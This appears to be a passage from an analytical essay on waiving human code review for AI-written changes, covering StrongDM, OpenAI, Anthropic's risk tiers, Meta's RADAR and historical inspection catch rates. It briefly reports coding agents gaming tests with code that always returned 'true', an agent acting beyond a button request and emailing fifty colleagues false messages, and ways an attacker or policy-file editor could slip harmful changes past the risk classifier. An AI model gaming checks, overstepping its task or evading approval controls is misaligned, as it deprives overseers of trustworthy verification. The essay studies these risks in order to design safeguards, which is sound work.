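StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can access a company's systems, has gone further than Monperrus proposes. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, co-founder Justin McCarthy (2026) gives two rules the company's AI team follows: "Code must not be written by humans" and "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The rules contain no exception for risky changes. Yet StrongDM's *Factory* lists an identity platform that handles sign-in among the team's products, and Monperrus would probably want a person to approve changes to code like that.

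StrongDM's team checks what the software does instead of reading the code. Ordinary tests weren't enough, because agents took shortcuts such as writing code that always returned "true". The team wrote scenarios, each describing something a user does from start to finish, and often stored them outside the code base so that an agent couldn't rewrite them to fit its code. The team measures "satisfaction", the share of runs through these scenarios that would probably satisfy the user, and a language model helps judge the runs. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the agents keep working until the scenarios kept outside the code base pass and stay passing.

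Many scenarios involve other companies' services, so the team built working imitations of Okta (a sign-in service), Slack, Jira and three Google office products. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these imitations, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services.

In the shop example, a scenario where a customer spends exactly 100 euros and compares the invoice with the checkout price would expose the defect that the reviewer and the tests missed. But somebody has to think of that scenario first, as with tests, and the model judging the runs may be wrong about what the user wanted.

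McCarthy gives no defect counts, but he says a team should spend at least $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units by which AI companies charge for using their models. That is $220,000 per engineer over 220 working days. The sum covers writing the code as well as checking it, but it makes Monperrus's claim of lower cost less obvious. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that the approach also upends how responsibility for software is assigned, and that existing regulation isn't ready for that.

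OpenAI ran a less strict experiment, in which people could review changes but didn't have to. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers, later seven, built an internal product for which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote every line. In five months they merged about 1,500 pull requests and ended up with about a million lines of code, an average of nearly 700 lines per pull request.

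Codex reviews its own change, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until they all approve. It can also start a separate copy of the product, operate it through a browser, read its logs, and record videos showing a bug and then its fix. Automatic checks enforce rules about how the parts of the program may depend on one another. People still set priorities, turn users' feedback into requirements, and judge the results.

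The agents also copied poor patterns they found in the code, and for a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning them up. They later gave most of this work to background agents. Lopopolo warns against assuming that the method will work elsewhere without similar investment, and says the team doesn't yet know how well such a system's design holds up over years. He gives no figures for escaped defects or the revert rate.

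Few checks can block a merge in this project because, as Lopopolo puts it, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That may be true of a test product with hundreds of internal users, but it is much less likely for software that moves customers' money.

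## The case for human approval only where the risk is high

A third policy sorts changes by risk and requires a human reviewer only for the high-risk ones. A reviewer with more changes than she can read properly could then leave low-risk ones, such as spelling corrections and extra log messages, to automated checks and read the rest carefully.

The most detailed public account of the policy comes from Anthropic, which sells tools for carrying it out. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the practices of the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude, the company's AI model, writes about 90 per cent of that product's code. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and without any rise in reverts or incidents. It counts human approvals and comments on each pull request and measures how long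 the request waits for a person. It also tracks revert and incident rates, because time saved on review could be lost to later repairs.

### The layers a change passes through

Most of the checking happens before a pull request is opened. Claude runs the tests, builds the program and runs a linter, a tool that flags common mistakes. A second agent then reads the diff without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote the code. According to @IT, a Japanese technology news site that summarised the post, engineers also give Claude something to compare its work with, such as a picture of the intended design. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, estimates that letting Claude verify its own work makes the final result two to three times better, but this is not a measurement.

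Once the pull request is open, required tests run on every platform the product supports, and a single failure blocks the merge. Several AI reviewers then search the change for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and only findings with enough votes become comments. Voting should reduce false alarms, but it can't catch a bug that all the reviewers missed, and it can discard a correct finding that only one agent recognized as correct.

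@IT reports that the reviewers leave out remarks purely about style and label the rest as important, minor or pre-existing (a bug that was in the code before this change). Each finding blocks the merge until somebody fixes it or closes the discussion with a reason. A separate security review can also block the merge.

Only then does the team's process settle whether a person must approve. A classifier, a program that assigns things to categories, reads the change and puts it in one of three risk tiers:

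- Low-tier changes need no human approval if they pass the automated reviews. Examples are documentation, wording, features only employees can use, and additions that stay behind a switch.
- Medium-tier changes need one person. They include ordinary product changes and some sensitive areas, such as the automatic updater and the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives its model.
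- High-tier changes need two people. This tier holds the riskiest code and a few cases that always require two approvals. In the online shop, the code that charges customers' cards would belong here.

A second classifier can still flag a change for human review when its tier doesn't require it, and changes to some parts of the code base always need human review.

Each approved change enters a merge queue, which reruns the checks on the latest shared code with that change applied. This catches pairs of changes that work separately but not together, such as when one renames a function and another adds a call to the old name.

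New behaviour usually reaches users behind a feature flag, a switch that can turn it off without a new release. Anthropic's employees get it first, then customers on the "latest" version, then those on the "stable" one. The author and an engineer on weekly duty watch for trouble and can turn off the flag or revert the change. After an incident, the team asks which layer should have caught the problem.

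Fast rollback is a large part of the argument for letting low-risk changes through without human approval. If a mislabelled button is live for an hour before somebody switches it off, a reviewer's time might well have cost the company more than the mistake did. But switching off a feature doesn't restore deleted files or make leaked addresses private again, so a sensible risk classification has to be based on whether the team could undo the damage as well as how likely the damage is.

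@IT reports that the team also has no mechanism yet to tighten the approval rules automatically when reverts or incidents rise, and that its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human approval.

### More than fifty reviews in one night

If every review finding blocks the merge, two agents can get stuck in a loop. An agent that writes code tends to act on every comment, however minor, and each fix sets off another review. According to @IT's account of the post, a pull request for an internal command-line tool went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair overnight.

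The team looked up when each flagged line had entered the code. About 59 per cent of the flagged code had been there at the first review, so the AI reviewer had mostly been finding old problems a few at a time, rather than new bugs introduced by the repairs.

The team then changed its rules for repeat reviews. The share of internal pull requests that passed after one round of review and repair rose from 65 to 78 per cent, and the share needing five or more rounds fell from 8.9 to 1.5 per cent. The average number of reviews before a pass fell from 2.08 to 1.32. These figures would improve in the same way if the reviewer stopped reporting valid problems, so the team also tracks how many known bugs it finds. The team tests this daily on a set of past pull requests that caused incidents or had to be reverted.

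A low-tier change that gets a clean first review can merge without being reviewed again. In the overnight case, the first review of the pull request missed much of what later reviews found, so a low-tier change could merge with problems that another review would have caught.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has a volume problem. Wang reports that about 2,500 changes a day entered the company's main repository in May 2026, and more than 30,000 a day in September. In the separate Claude Code repository, merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40 per cent.

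These are the company's own figures, with no control group, and they help Anthropic sell the method. The models, the tests and the mix of work may all have changed over those months. If small, safe changes made up more of the total in September, the reverted share would have fallen even with no improvement in review. The number of reverted changes can also rise while their share falls. If merges exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40 per cent, the team reverted 20 per cent more changes than before.

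The figures also combine the tiers. Judging the policy would require comparing how often low-tier changes caused problems with how often similar changes approved by a person did. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because the revert rate is only a proxy for escaped defects.

Anthropic's teams don't all work this way. The newsletter Second Thoughts quotes the company's account of how seven engineers took five months to replace its system for storing code. They still reviewed every change request, but examined what it was meant to do instead of reading every line. That is a reasonable choice for software that all the company's other code depends on, and it suggests that "human approval" can involve different amounts of reading even within one company.

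Responsibility is also less clear than when each change has a named approver. The programmer Simon Willison reports that Claude Tag, an agent that employees use through the chat program Slack, now merges 65 per cent of the Claude Code team's product engineering pull requests. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes the company's engineers as "owning final approval". That is hard to reconcile with a tier that needs no approver, unless owning an approval means taking responsibility for the change afterwards. The Claude Code team's norm is "You land it, you own it", so whoever merges a small or medium change usually repairs it too.

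As for shared understanding, @IT reports that nobody on the team has a complete picture of Claude Code, and that the team thinks nobody needs one. Engineers who want to understand part of the code ask Claude to explain it, which helps only if they think to ask.

### How other companies divide the work

Meta uses a more elaborate version of the same idea. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which uses a statistical model to score each change by how likely it is to cause an incident. For human-written changes, only the safest 5 per cent qualify by default. For AI-written changes, the usual limit in one group of teams is the safest 20 per cent, or 50 per cent for kinds of change with a good record, including no incidents in the past 60 days. A language model then reads the change and must rate its confidence that the change is safe at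 8 out of 10 or higher. Code covered by the American law on financial reporting never qualifies.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Reverts were a third as common among the changes it reviewed as among other changes, and incidents a fiftieth as common. But RADAR selects the changes that look safest, so they should do better than the rest even if its review catches nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes at random. They add in a footnote that experts examined the incidents and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer", which presumably means that a reviewer wouldn't have caught them. If so, this is better evidence for the policy than the two ratios, though it relies on judgements made after the incidents.

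Intercom, a customer-service software company, makes a similar claim. According to Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now*, Intercom lets more than 19 per cent of its pull requests through with no human reviewer, and in one part of its code it reverted 0.53 per cent of AI-written changes and 5.39 per cent of human-written ones. These revert rates compare who wrote the changes, not how they were approved, and people may have kept the harder tasks for themselves. Intercom also says that all its past outages came from changes a person had approved. That shows human approval is fallible, but if people approved nearly every change at the time, nearly every outage would have come from an approved change anyway.

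A team at Google Cloud uses risk assessment to show human reviewers where to look, but still requires them to review the change. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) writes that each of her team's pull requests carries an AI-written summary of what changes, what might break and how risky the change is. To avoid 12-hour waits between time zones, a reviewer can approve a change on condition that it later passes its tests.

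This keeps a person in the process, but developers still have to answer every request. Boonstra describes "approval fatigue", in which developers faced with a stream of small requests start clicking "Approve" by reflex. Tiers would reduce the number of requests, so her account is as useful to defenders of the Claude Code team's policy as to its critics.

Other companies can now buy AI code review that can approve changes without a human. When Anthropic released its Code Review product in March 2026, The Decoder's *Claude Code gets parallel AI agents that review code for bugs* noted that approval stayed with the developer. In April, Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) described an internal system of up to seven specialised AI reviewers that approves clean code and blocks code with serious problems. In September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*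 (2026) announced an approval feature that is off unless a customer turns it on.

Anthropic followed on 23 November 2026 with Claude Ship. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* describes its three parts. Code Review looks for problems, PR Steward repairs them and deals with failing tests, and Claude Approvals approves whatever the customer's policy allows. The policy, a file in the customer's repository, can let Claude approve routine changes on its own and require a person to approve others. It can also include classifiers that the team writes in ordinary language.

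Anthropic warns that the tool "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. The company recommends that most customers start in observe-only mode before making Claude's approval a condition for merging. Comparing Claude's verdicts with those of human reviewers during that period would give a team some evidence of how well Claude reviews the team's code.

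Two details of the set-up can defeat the policy. As with other instruction files, anyone who can edit the policy file without a person's approval can get around the rules, in this case by moving changes into the exempt tier. Anthropic's course page *ai in the pr review loop* also points out that GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the number a project requires. A team that wants a person to approve changes must therefore require approval from the named owners of the code.

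### Risky changes that look safe

Under any of these schemes that waive human approval, if the classifier puts a dangerous change in the low tier, the only person who sees it may be the one who asked for it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a one-line change that looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly, but would have broken a service's authentication. In another case, Boonstra asked an agent running without approval prompts to create a button. The agent also clicked the button in a browser and connected to an obsolete email agent, and fifty colleagues received false messages. Code review might not have prevented this, but the case shows that a small request can have serious consequences.

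Suppose a team makes 10,000 changes a month, and 100 of them contain one serious defect each. The classifier puts 6,000 changes in the low-risk tier, including 10 of the defective ones. It is right about 99.8 per cent of the changes in that tier, but a tenth of the serious defects get no human review.

Suppose automated checks catch 70 per cent of serious defects in every tier, and human reviewers catch 60 per cent of what remains in the changes they read. Of the 10 defects in the low tier, 3 escape on average. Of the other 90, automated checks miss 27 and reviewers catch 16.2 of those, so 10.8 escape. The total is 13.8, compared with 12 if people had reviewed all 10,000 changes equally well.

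In general, with D serious defects, an automated catch rate a, a human catch rate h and a share m of the defects wrongly placed in the low tier,

escaped defects = D × (1 − a) × [m + (1 − m) × (1 − h)]

Even with perfect human reviewers in the upper tiers (h = 1), this can't fall below D × (1 − a) × m, which is 3 in the example. The classifier's miss rate therefore limits how much human review can improve safety.

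The comparison with universal review slightly understates the benefit of tiers, because reviewers who read 4,000 changes should catch a larger share of defects than reviewers who read 10,000. To match universal review, their catch rate has to rise from h to h ÷ (1 − m). Here that is a rise from 60 to 67 per cent, which seems achievable when they have two and a half times as long for each change. A worse classifier would soon make matching universal review impossible. If m were 40 per cent, the reviewers would have to catch every defect in the changes they read.

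A miss rate of 40 per cent is plausible. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with an example in which it flags 10 per cent of changes and catches 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. A team that required human review only for the flagged changes would exempt the other 40 per cent of incident-causing changes. Meta is more cautious, since most of its limits exempt only the safest 5 to 50 per cent of changes, which must also pass the other checks. But one part of the company has in effect switched the score off for automated changes and relies on the language model's assessment.

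The example also assumes that automated checks work equally well in every tier. They may do worse on the misplaced changes, because whatever led the classifier to rate a change as harmless could also mislead an AI reviewer. If the checks caught only 30 per cent of the 10 defects in those changes, 7 would escape instead of 3. The Claude Code team's second classifier could reduce the number of misplaced defects below 10, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

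An average miss rate is a poor guide to the risk of deliberate attacks, because an attacker can study which changes the classifier exempts and disguise a harmful one to match. For example, the attacker could add harmful code that is switched off, then switch it on in a later change. If the disguise worked, separation of duties would depend entirely on the automated reviewers.

### Auditing the low tier

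A team can easily get a first estimate of the miss rate by running its classifier on past changes that caused incidents. If the classifier puts 10 out of 100 in the low tier, the miss rate is probably between 5 and 18 per cent. The Claude Code team's collection of failed pull requests would suit this test. But such a collection contains only failures that somebody noticed, and if most of them date from before coding agents, they may not resemble failures in today's code.

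Random audits would cover the unnoticed defects. Each month the team would pick some low-tier changes at random and have a person review them as thoroughly as if they were high-risk, ideally mixed with ordinary reviews so that the auditor doesn't know which are which. The team would then scale up the number of serious defects found in the sample to estimate how many got through in the whole tier. To calculate m, it would divide all the serious defects in the low tier, including those that automated checks caught, by the total across all tiers.

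Serious defects in the low tier are rare, so an audit needs a large sample to find them. In the example, 3 of the 6,000 low-tier changes each month still contain a serious defect after the automated checks. An audit of 300 changes a month would include one of these about every seven months, and an auditor who catches 60 per cent of them would find one about every eleven months.

A clean audit is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If a random sample of n changes contains no defects, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the defect rate at about 3 ÷ n. For one month's 300 audited changes, that limit is 1 per cent, or 60 defective changes a month in the tier. Six clean months would lower it to 10 a month, or about 17 after allowing for defects the auditor misses, which is still more than the 12 a month that escaped under universal review. Audits of this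 size would expose a badly broken classifier within a few months, but would take years to show that a good one was as safe as hoped.

The team could learn faster by auditing more of the changes on which its two classifiers disagreed, and giving each of those less weight in the estimate. It could also plant known defects to measure how many the auditors catch, as long as it removed them before release. At Meta, some human-written changes already merge immediately and a person reviews them afterwards. Audits done the same way wouldn't delay any merges. At ten minutes a change, 300 audits would take 50 hours a month, while reading every change in the low tier would take 1,000.

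## How many defects formal inspections caught

Whether a person must read every change depends partly on how many defects human reviewers find. The highest figures come from formal inspections, in which several trained people spent hours on a few hundred lines of code. A colleague who reads a pull request alone between other tasks is unlikely to do better, so these figures are a rough upper limit for human review.

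### Fagan's procedure

Michael Fagan came to software from hardware engineering, where a mistake that reached production meant scrapping parts. Fagan (2002) writes in *A History of Software Inspections* that he switched in 1971, and that his team at IBM then spent three and a half years repeatedly changing the number and roles of inspectors and measuring the results.

His 1976 paper numbers five steps, starting with the overview. Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, put planning before them, which makes six:

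1. Planning. Somebody checks that the material is ready (code must compile without errors) and picks a team, usually of four. The moderator should preferably come from an unrelated project.
2. Overview. The designer explains to the whole team what the material does. Fagan considered this step unnecessary for code.
3. Preparation. Each member studies the material alone, along with a ranked list of the kinds of error that recent inspections found. The aim is to understand the material, though some errors turn up.
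4. Meeting. A reader, usually the coder, paraphrases every piece of logic, and the others interrupt when they see an error. The moderator records it, marks it as major or minor, and moves on without letting the team look for a solution.
5. Rework. The author fixes every recorded error.
6. Follow-up. The moderator checks the fixes. If more than 5 per cent of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

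Inspection meetings lasted two hours at most, because teams found fewer errors after that. Teams inspecting operating-system code covered about 150 lines an hour in meetings, and the whole process took four people a combined 90 to 100 hours per thousand lines. At that pace, a 300-line pull request would take each person about seven hours. Teams inspecting simpler business programs went four to six times faster.

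### What the 82 per cent refers to

Fagan's figure of 82 per cent comes from a single program that two programmers at the insurer Aetna wrote in 1975 in COBOL, a language for business software. It had eight modules and 4,439 statements, not counting comments. Teams of three to five people inspected the design and later the code. Per thousand statements, the two inspections found 38 errors and testing found another 8. None turned up in six months of use. The inspectors therefore found 38 of every 46 known errors, or a little over 82 per cent.

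This figure includes errors that the team found in the design before anybody had written the code, so it is not a catch rate for code review. Fagan doesn't give separate figures for the two inspections. As a rough estimate, if half the errors arose in the design and half in the coding, and both inspections caught the same share of the errors present at the time, that share was about 72 per cent. Fagan also reports an IBM operating-system project in which the two inspections found about two thirds of all errors reported during development. On the same assumptions, each inspection caught about 54 per cent.

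Fagan also counted some maintainability issues as errors. His sample error list includes a comment that needed expanding, and his reporting form has a line for maintainability. Tests can't find an unclear comment, so counting such issues raises the inspectors' share of the errors found. This probably didn't distort the Aetna figure much, because 51 per cent of the errors the inspectors found were logic errors. If only those logic errors and the 8 errors found in testing count as defects, the inspectors still caught 71 per cent of them.

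To show that inspections were worth the time, Fagan studied part of an IBM operating system that three people had designed and 13 had coded. Later testing found 38 per cent fewer errors per thousand lines in the inspected code than in code that had gone through walk-throughs, which are looser group reviews led by the programmer who wrote the code. Both samples had been reviewed by people, so the result doesn't show how much better inspection is than no review. The samples were also different pieces of code, which may have started with different numbers of errors.

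According to Fagan, inspecting the design saved 94 hours of work per thousand lines, and inspecting the code saved another 51. A third inspection, after the programmers had tested their own code, took 20 hours more than it saved. Most teams today run the tests before a person reads the change, so their reviews are closer to the third inspection than to the first two.

Fagan warned that these results depended on many factors and did not represent every situation. He had developed the method and later headed a company that promoted it.

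### 203 inspections at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs planetary missions for NASA, adopted Fagan's procedure in 1987 and added time for discussing solutions. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990) describes 203 inspections on five projects there between February 1987 and April 1990. Only 34 of these were code inspections, and the rest covered requirements, designs and test plans.

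In an average inspection, about five people spent a total of 27.7 hours on 35 pages. They found 4.2 major defects, which would have made the system fail or miss a requirement, and 13 minor ones. Each defect took 1.1 hours to find and 0.5 hours to fix. On recent projects at the laboratory, fixing each defect found in formal testing had taken 5 to 17 hours.

The gap is smaller than it looks because most of the defects were minor, and many of those would never have made a test fail. The inspectors spent 6.6 hours for each major defect they found, which is within the range for testing. The averages also leave out 11 inspections that broke the laboratory's basic rules, so they describe only inspections that followed those rules.

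Kelly and colleagues report that code inspections found about three times as many defects per page as audits by a single reviewer, but they give no catch rate. All of the audited code was new, while most of the inspected code was reused, so some of its defects had probably been fixed already. This suggests that a single reviewer misses many defects, although inspectors and auditors may have been looking for different things.

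### Reading code compared with testing it

Company records can't show whether reading finds more than testing does, because the tests run on code that people have already inspected. Basili and Selby avoided this problem with a controlled experiment, reported in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985; journal version 1987). They gave four small programs with 34 known faults to 32 professionals from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation and to 42 advanced students. Some faults were the original programmers' mistakes, and the researchers planted the rest.

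Each participant worked on three programs and used three techniques. In code reading, they worked out what each small piece of the program did, combined these into a description of the whole, and compared that with the specification. In functional testing, they wrote tests from the specification, and in structural testing, they wrote tests until every statement had run at least once.

The professionals found more faults, and more per hour, by reading than by functional or structural testing. In one group of students, reading and functional testing did equally well and both beat structural testing, while in the other group all three techniques did about the same. The code had no comments, which made it harder to read than usual.

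*A comparison of software verification techniques*, from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, gives the same ranking and reports that reading was both the most effective technique and the cheapest. It probably describes the same trial with NASA's programmers, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

Readers found more interface faults, which lie in the connections between parts of a program, and functional testers found more control faults, which send a program down the wrong path. A team that uses both methods should therefore find more faults than one that uses only the better method. Readers also gave the most accurate estimates of how many faults they had found, which is useful when a reviewer has to decide whether a change is ready to approve.

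The experiment supports careful reading by people who have a written specification and a method. It is weaker evidence of how reading compares with testing today, since a modern team can rerun thousands of automated tests on every change.

### Benefits overstated and costs understated

By 1995, many companies had published estimates of the time that inspections saved them. Porter, Siy and Votta accepted that inspections find defects but argued that the estimates often exaggerated the benefits and left out some of the costs. They objected to four assumptions:

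- Every defect found in an inspection would otherwise have reached customers. In fact, tests would have caught some of them.
- Inspectors find the same kinds of defect as tests. In fact, many of the issues they raise don't affect how the program behaves.
- Each defect found early shortens testing by a fixed amount. In the reviewers' experience, testers ran the same tests whether or not anyone had inspected the code.
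- Old figures still apply. By 1995 those from IBM were about 20 years old, and faster computers had made testing cheaper.

Bell-Northern Research, a telecommunications laboratory, relied on the first assumption when it claimed that an hour of inspection saved 33 hours of maintenance. It counted every defect found in an inspection as saving the hours needed to repair one that a customer had reported. The comparison between inspection and testing at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory relied on the second assumption.

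An estimate from Hewlett-Packard shows how much the assumptions matter. Inspectors there spent 90 hours and found 12 critical defects and 78 noncritical ones. The company valued each critical defect at 20 hours of later testing and each noncritical one at 6 hours of maintenance:

12 × 20 + 78 × 6 − 90 = 618 hours saved

But Porter and colleagues point out that early testing on the same project took about 6 hours to find and fix each defect. If that testing would have caught the critical defects, the saving falls to 450 hours. If the noncritical defects would also have caused no later work, the inspections took 18 hours more than they saved. That last figure is surely too pessimistic, but it shows that the result depends mainly on how much later work the noncritical defects would have caused, which the company had only estimated.

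Delay was the drawback of inspections that companies most often overlooked. A typical release of AT&T's software for telephone switches needed about 1,500 inspections, each with at least four people who had to be free at the same time. Porter and colleagues estimate that inspections lengthened one release from 60 weeks to 70.

Most of this criticism concerns the value of catching a defect, so it doesn't refute the published catch rates. But one of the studies they review casts doubt on whether catching more defects in inspections means that fewer reach customers. Rifkin and Deimel found from a company's records that inspections had reduced the number of defects found in testing but had not significantly reduced the number that customers reported. The inspectors there may mostly have caught defects that the tests would have caught anyway.

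### Who inspects and what they inspect

Fagan recommended teams of four, and other researchers proposed several small teams or repeated inspections of the same code. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) tested these ideas on a real project at Lucent Technologies, formerly part of AT&T. From June 1994 to December 1995, developers building a compiler, a program that translates code into another form, held 88 inspections. The researchers randomly assigned each inspection one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers, drawn at random from a pool of 11. When there were two teams, the researchers also chose at random whether the author had to fix the defects the first team found before the second team started.

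Teams of two found as many defects per thousand lines as teams of four, and single reviewers found fewer. Splitting four reviewers into two teams of two made no difference. Making the author fix the defects between sessions brought no reliable gain, and for two-person teams it raised the median wait from about 10 working days to 20. The researchers stopped using that arrangement after four inspections.

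These results suggest that a team could cut its reviewers from four to two and still find almost as many defects. But only 13 inspections had four reviewers, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage for the larger teams. The researchers compared the number of defects found, not the catch rate, but random assignment makes that comparison fair on average.

The result is also odd because two reviewers of the same code seldom found the same defects. The typical inspection had no overlap, so four reviewers should have found considerably more than two. Porter and colleagues suspect that larger groups dismissed more issues at the meeting, including some real defects. Under capture-recapture reasoning, so little overlap also suggests that each reviewer found only a small share of the defects, though the researchers judged their data unsuitable for a proper estimate.

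Of the issues that teams recorded at inspection meetings, 18 per cent were true defects, 60 per cent concerned style or readability, and 22 per cent needed no change. The Microsoft reviewers whom Bacchelli and Bird studied also commented mostly on things other than defects.

The number of defects found still varied widely between inspections organised in the same way. *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) found that the size of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to, and the presence of two particular reviewers explained about half of the variation. Those two reviewers accounted for more than eight times as much of the variation as team size, number of sessions and repairs between sessions combined.

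The effect of the code is hard to interpret, because a longer or more difficult piece probably contains more defects. The effect of the reviewers is better evidence about catch rates, since the researchers assigned them at random. The estimate of that effect may still be too high, because the statistical method selected the two reviewers who best fitted the data, and all the data came from one project.

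Porter and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop rearranging the process and work on how reviewers read. Rifkin and Deimel had some evidence for this. After one development group at the same company took a day and a half of training in reading programs, the defects its customers reported fell by 90 per cent, while two untrained groups saw no change. Because only one group was trained, something else may have caused the drop. An experiment with 48 graduate students also supports their conclusion. Teams whose members each followed a procedure for finding particular kinds of defect caught more than teams using a checklist or no method, though all the teams were reading requirements, not code.

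### How much the meeting adds

Fagan saw the meeting as the step in which people find errors. In a survey of AT&T developers, 79 per cent said inspections work partly because of the combined effect of people working together. If Fagan and these developers were right, modern peer review, which usually has no meeting, lacks an important part of what made inspections work.

The usual measure is the share of the defects found in an inspection that nobody had noticed before the meeting. The software engineer Watts Humphrey put it at about 25 per cent for well-run inspections. Lawrence Votta, who co-wrote the 1995 review, measured only about 5 per cent in design inspections at AT&T. The Lucent experiment, in which Votta also took part, later gave 30 per cent.

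Porter and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap. Votta studied designs, while the Lucent teams inspected code. Design teams were larger, so more people had a chance to find each defect before the meeting, and they may have prepared more thoroughly because design mistakes do more damage. If so, finding a high share of defects at the meeting doesn't necessarily mean that the meeting was good, because reviewers who skim the code beforehand leave more defects to find there.

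People at a meeting also spend another hour or two on the code, and they might have found the same defects by spending that time alone. In 1995, Porter and colleagues tested this with 21 graduate students, who inspected requirements documents in one of three ways. Some read only to prepare and then looked for defects at a meeting. Others looked for defects alone and then met. A third group looked for defects alone twice and never met. The students who never met found the most new defects in the second phase and the most in total. The sample was small, but the result suggests that the extra time accounted for much of what the meetings found.

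In the experiment with 48 students, teams also failed to record at their meetings some defects that a member had found alone, and these losses cancelled out the gains from meeting.

How much a team loses by dropping the meeting depends on what replaces it. If inspectors catch 60 per cent of defects and first notice 30 per cent of those at the meeting, dropping it without a replacement would cut the catch rate to 42 per cent. If the meeting's share is only 5 per cent, Votta's figure, the rate would fall to 57 per cent. Reviewers who spent the meeting time reading alone might lose nothing, but teams using modern peer review usually save that time instead.

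### The range of catch rates

Fagan's 1976 paper and the 1995 review by Porter and colleagues together give six catch rates for inspections:

| Inspectors | Material | Share caught | Defects counted in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM developers | 6,000-line program | 93% | All found over the program's life |
| Aetna developers | Design and code of a 4,439-statement program | 82% | All found through six months of use |
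| Developers at Bull HN, a computer maker | One software project | 70% | All found by the end of system testing |
| IBM developers | Design and code of operating-system software | About 67% | All reported during development |
| 14 graduate students | C program of more than 4,000 lines | 67% | 45 that researchers had planted |
| Teams of three graduate students | Requirements document | 35% on average | 99 that researchers had planted |

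The industrial figures are upper limits, since nobody knows how many defects were never found. If another 8 errors per thousand statements in the Aetna program were never found, the inspectors caught 70 per cent of the errors, not 82. The Bull HN total includes only defects found before customers used the software. Companies are also more likely to publish figures from a project that went well.

Experiments with planted defects avoid this problem but have others, which can push the result either way. Students reading an unfamiliar document have less relevant knowledge than developers reading a colleague's code, and less reason to care about the outcome. This may help explain the 35 per cent, though requirements may also be harder to check than code. Together, the nine teams in that experiment found 78 per cent of the defects, so most were visible to somebody.

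The design of the experiment with the C program, by contrast, favoured the inspectors. They worked in four phases, each aimed at certain kinds of defect, and the researchers had planted defects of those kinds, whereas real defects are less likely to match a checklist.

The two figures above 80 per cent are Fagan's own and come from small programs, and the one from Aetna covers the design as well as the code. Splitting the Aetna figure between design and code gave about 72 per cent for the code inspection, and the same split of Fagan's operating-system figure gave about 54 per cent. The figures for Bull HN and the C program fall between these, so a trained team inspecting code probably caught between half and three quarters of the defects. The Lucent reviewers differed so much that an average team's catch rate is a poor guide to what any one reviewer would find.

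## How many defects modern peer review catches

Most research on modern peer review uses review comments, approvals and later bug reports. These records show what reviewers discuss and which approved changes later needed fixing, but not what share of the defects reviewers caught. The closest estimates of that share come from experiments in which researchers planted flaws in a change and asked programmers to review it.

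### What reviewers at Microsoft comment on

Bacchelli and Bird compared what people at Microsoft wanted from code review with what they wrote in review comments. Finding defects was the top reason for review for 44 per cent of the programmers and testers surveyed, and improving code that already worked was the top reason for 39 per cent. The researchers then took 200 random discussion threads from CodeFlow, the company's review tool, and sorted the 570 comments in them into nine categories.

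Code improvements were the largest category, with 165 comments split almost evenly among better coding practices, unnecessary code and readability. Questions and answers about what the change did came second. Defects came fourth, with 78 comments. Of those, 65 concerned logic, mostly simple slips such as a wrong condition or a forgotten corner case. Only six raised a high-level problem, and five raised a security problem.

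Bacchelli and Bird think reviewers find few deep defects because they don't understand the change well enough. In the survey, programmers said that finding defects took more understanding than any other aim of review, and 91 per cent said they needed longer to review files they didn't know. A reviewer short of time can still comment on the layout, and one senior developer had seen colleagues do this and miss security problems in the same code.

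The true share of comments about defects could be higher or lower than 14 per cent because of how the researchers sampled and counted comments. They drew only threads with at least two comments, which excluded comments about obvious mistakes that the author fixed without replying. They also counted replies, which gives a long argument about a variable name more weight than a short exchange about a crash.

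Two years later, three other Microsoft employees, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, gave a similar figure in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a two-page summary of a conference talk. They report that about 15 per cent of review comments indicate a possible defect and at least half concern maintainability, but they don't say how many comments they counted or who classified them. In a later discussion in Communications of the ACM, Czerwonka repeated both figures, and Greiler said that the comments people found most useful included those about functional faults and missing validation checks. Defect comments may therefore make up a large share of the comments code authors value, despite being a small share of the total.

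Researchers have also sorted the changes that programmers made during review, instead of the comments. In open-source, company and student projects, they found about three maintainability fixes for every functional one. Defects therefore account for about 25 per cent of changes, compared with about 15 per cent of comments. The shares may differ because many comments are questions or replies that don't lead to a change.

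### Why a share of comments can't show that reviews miss bugs

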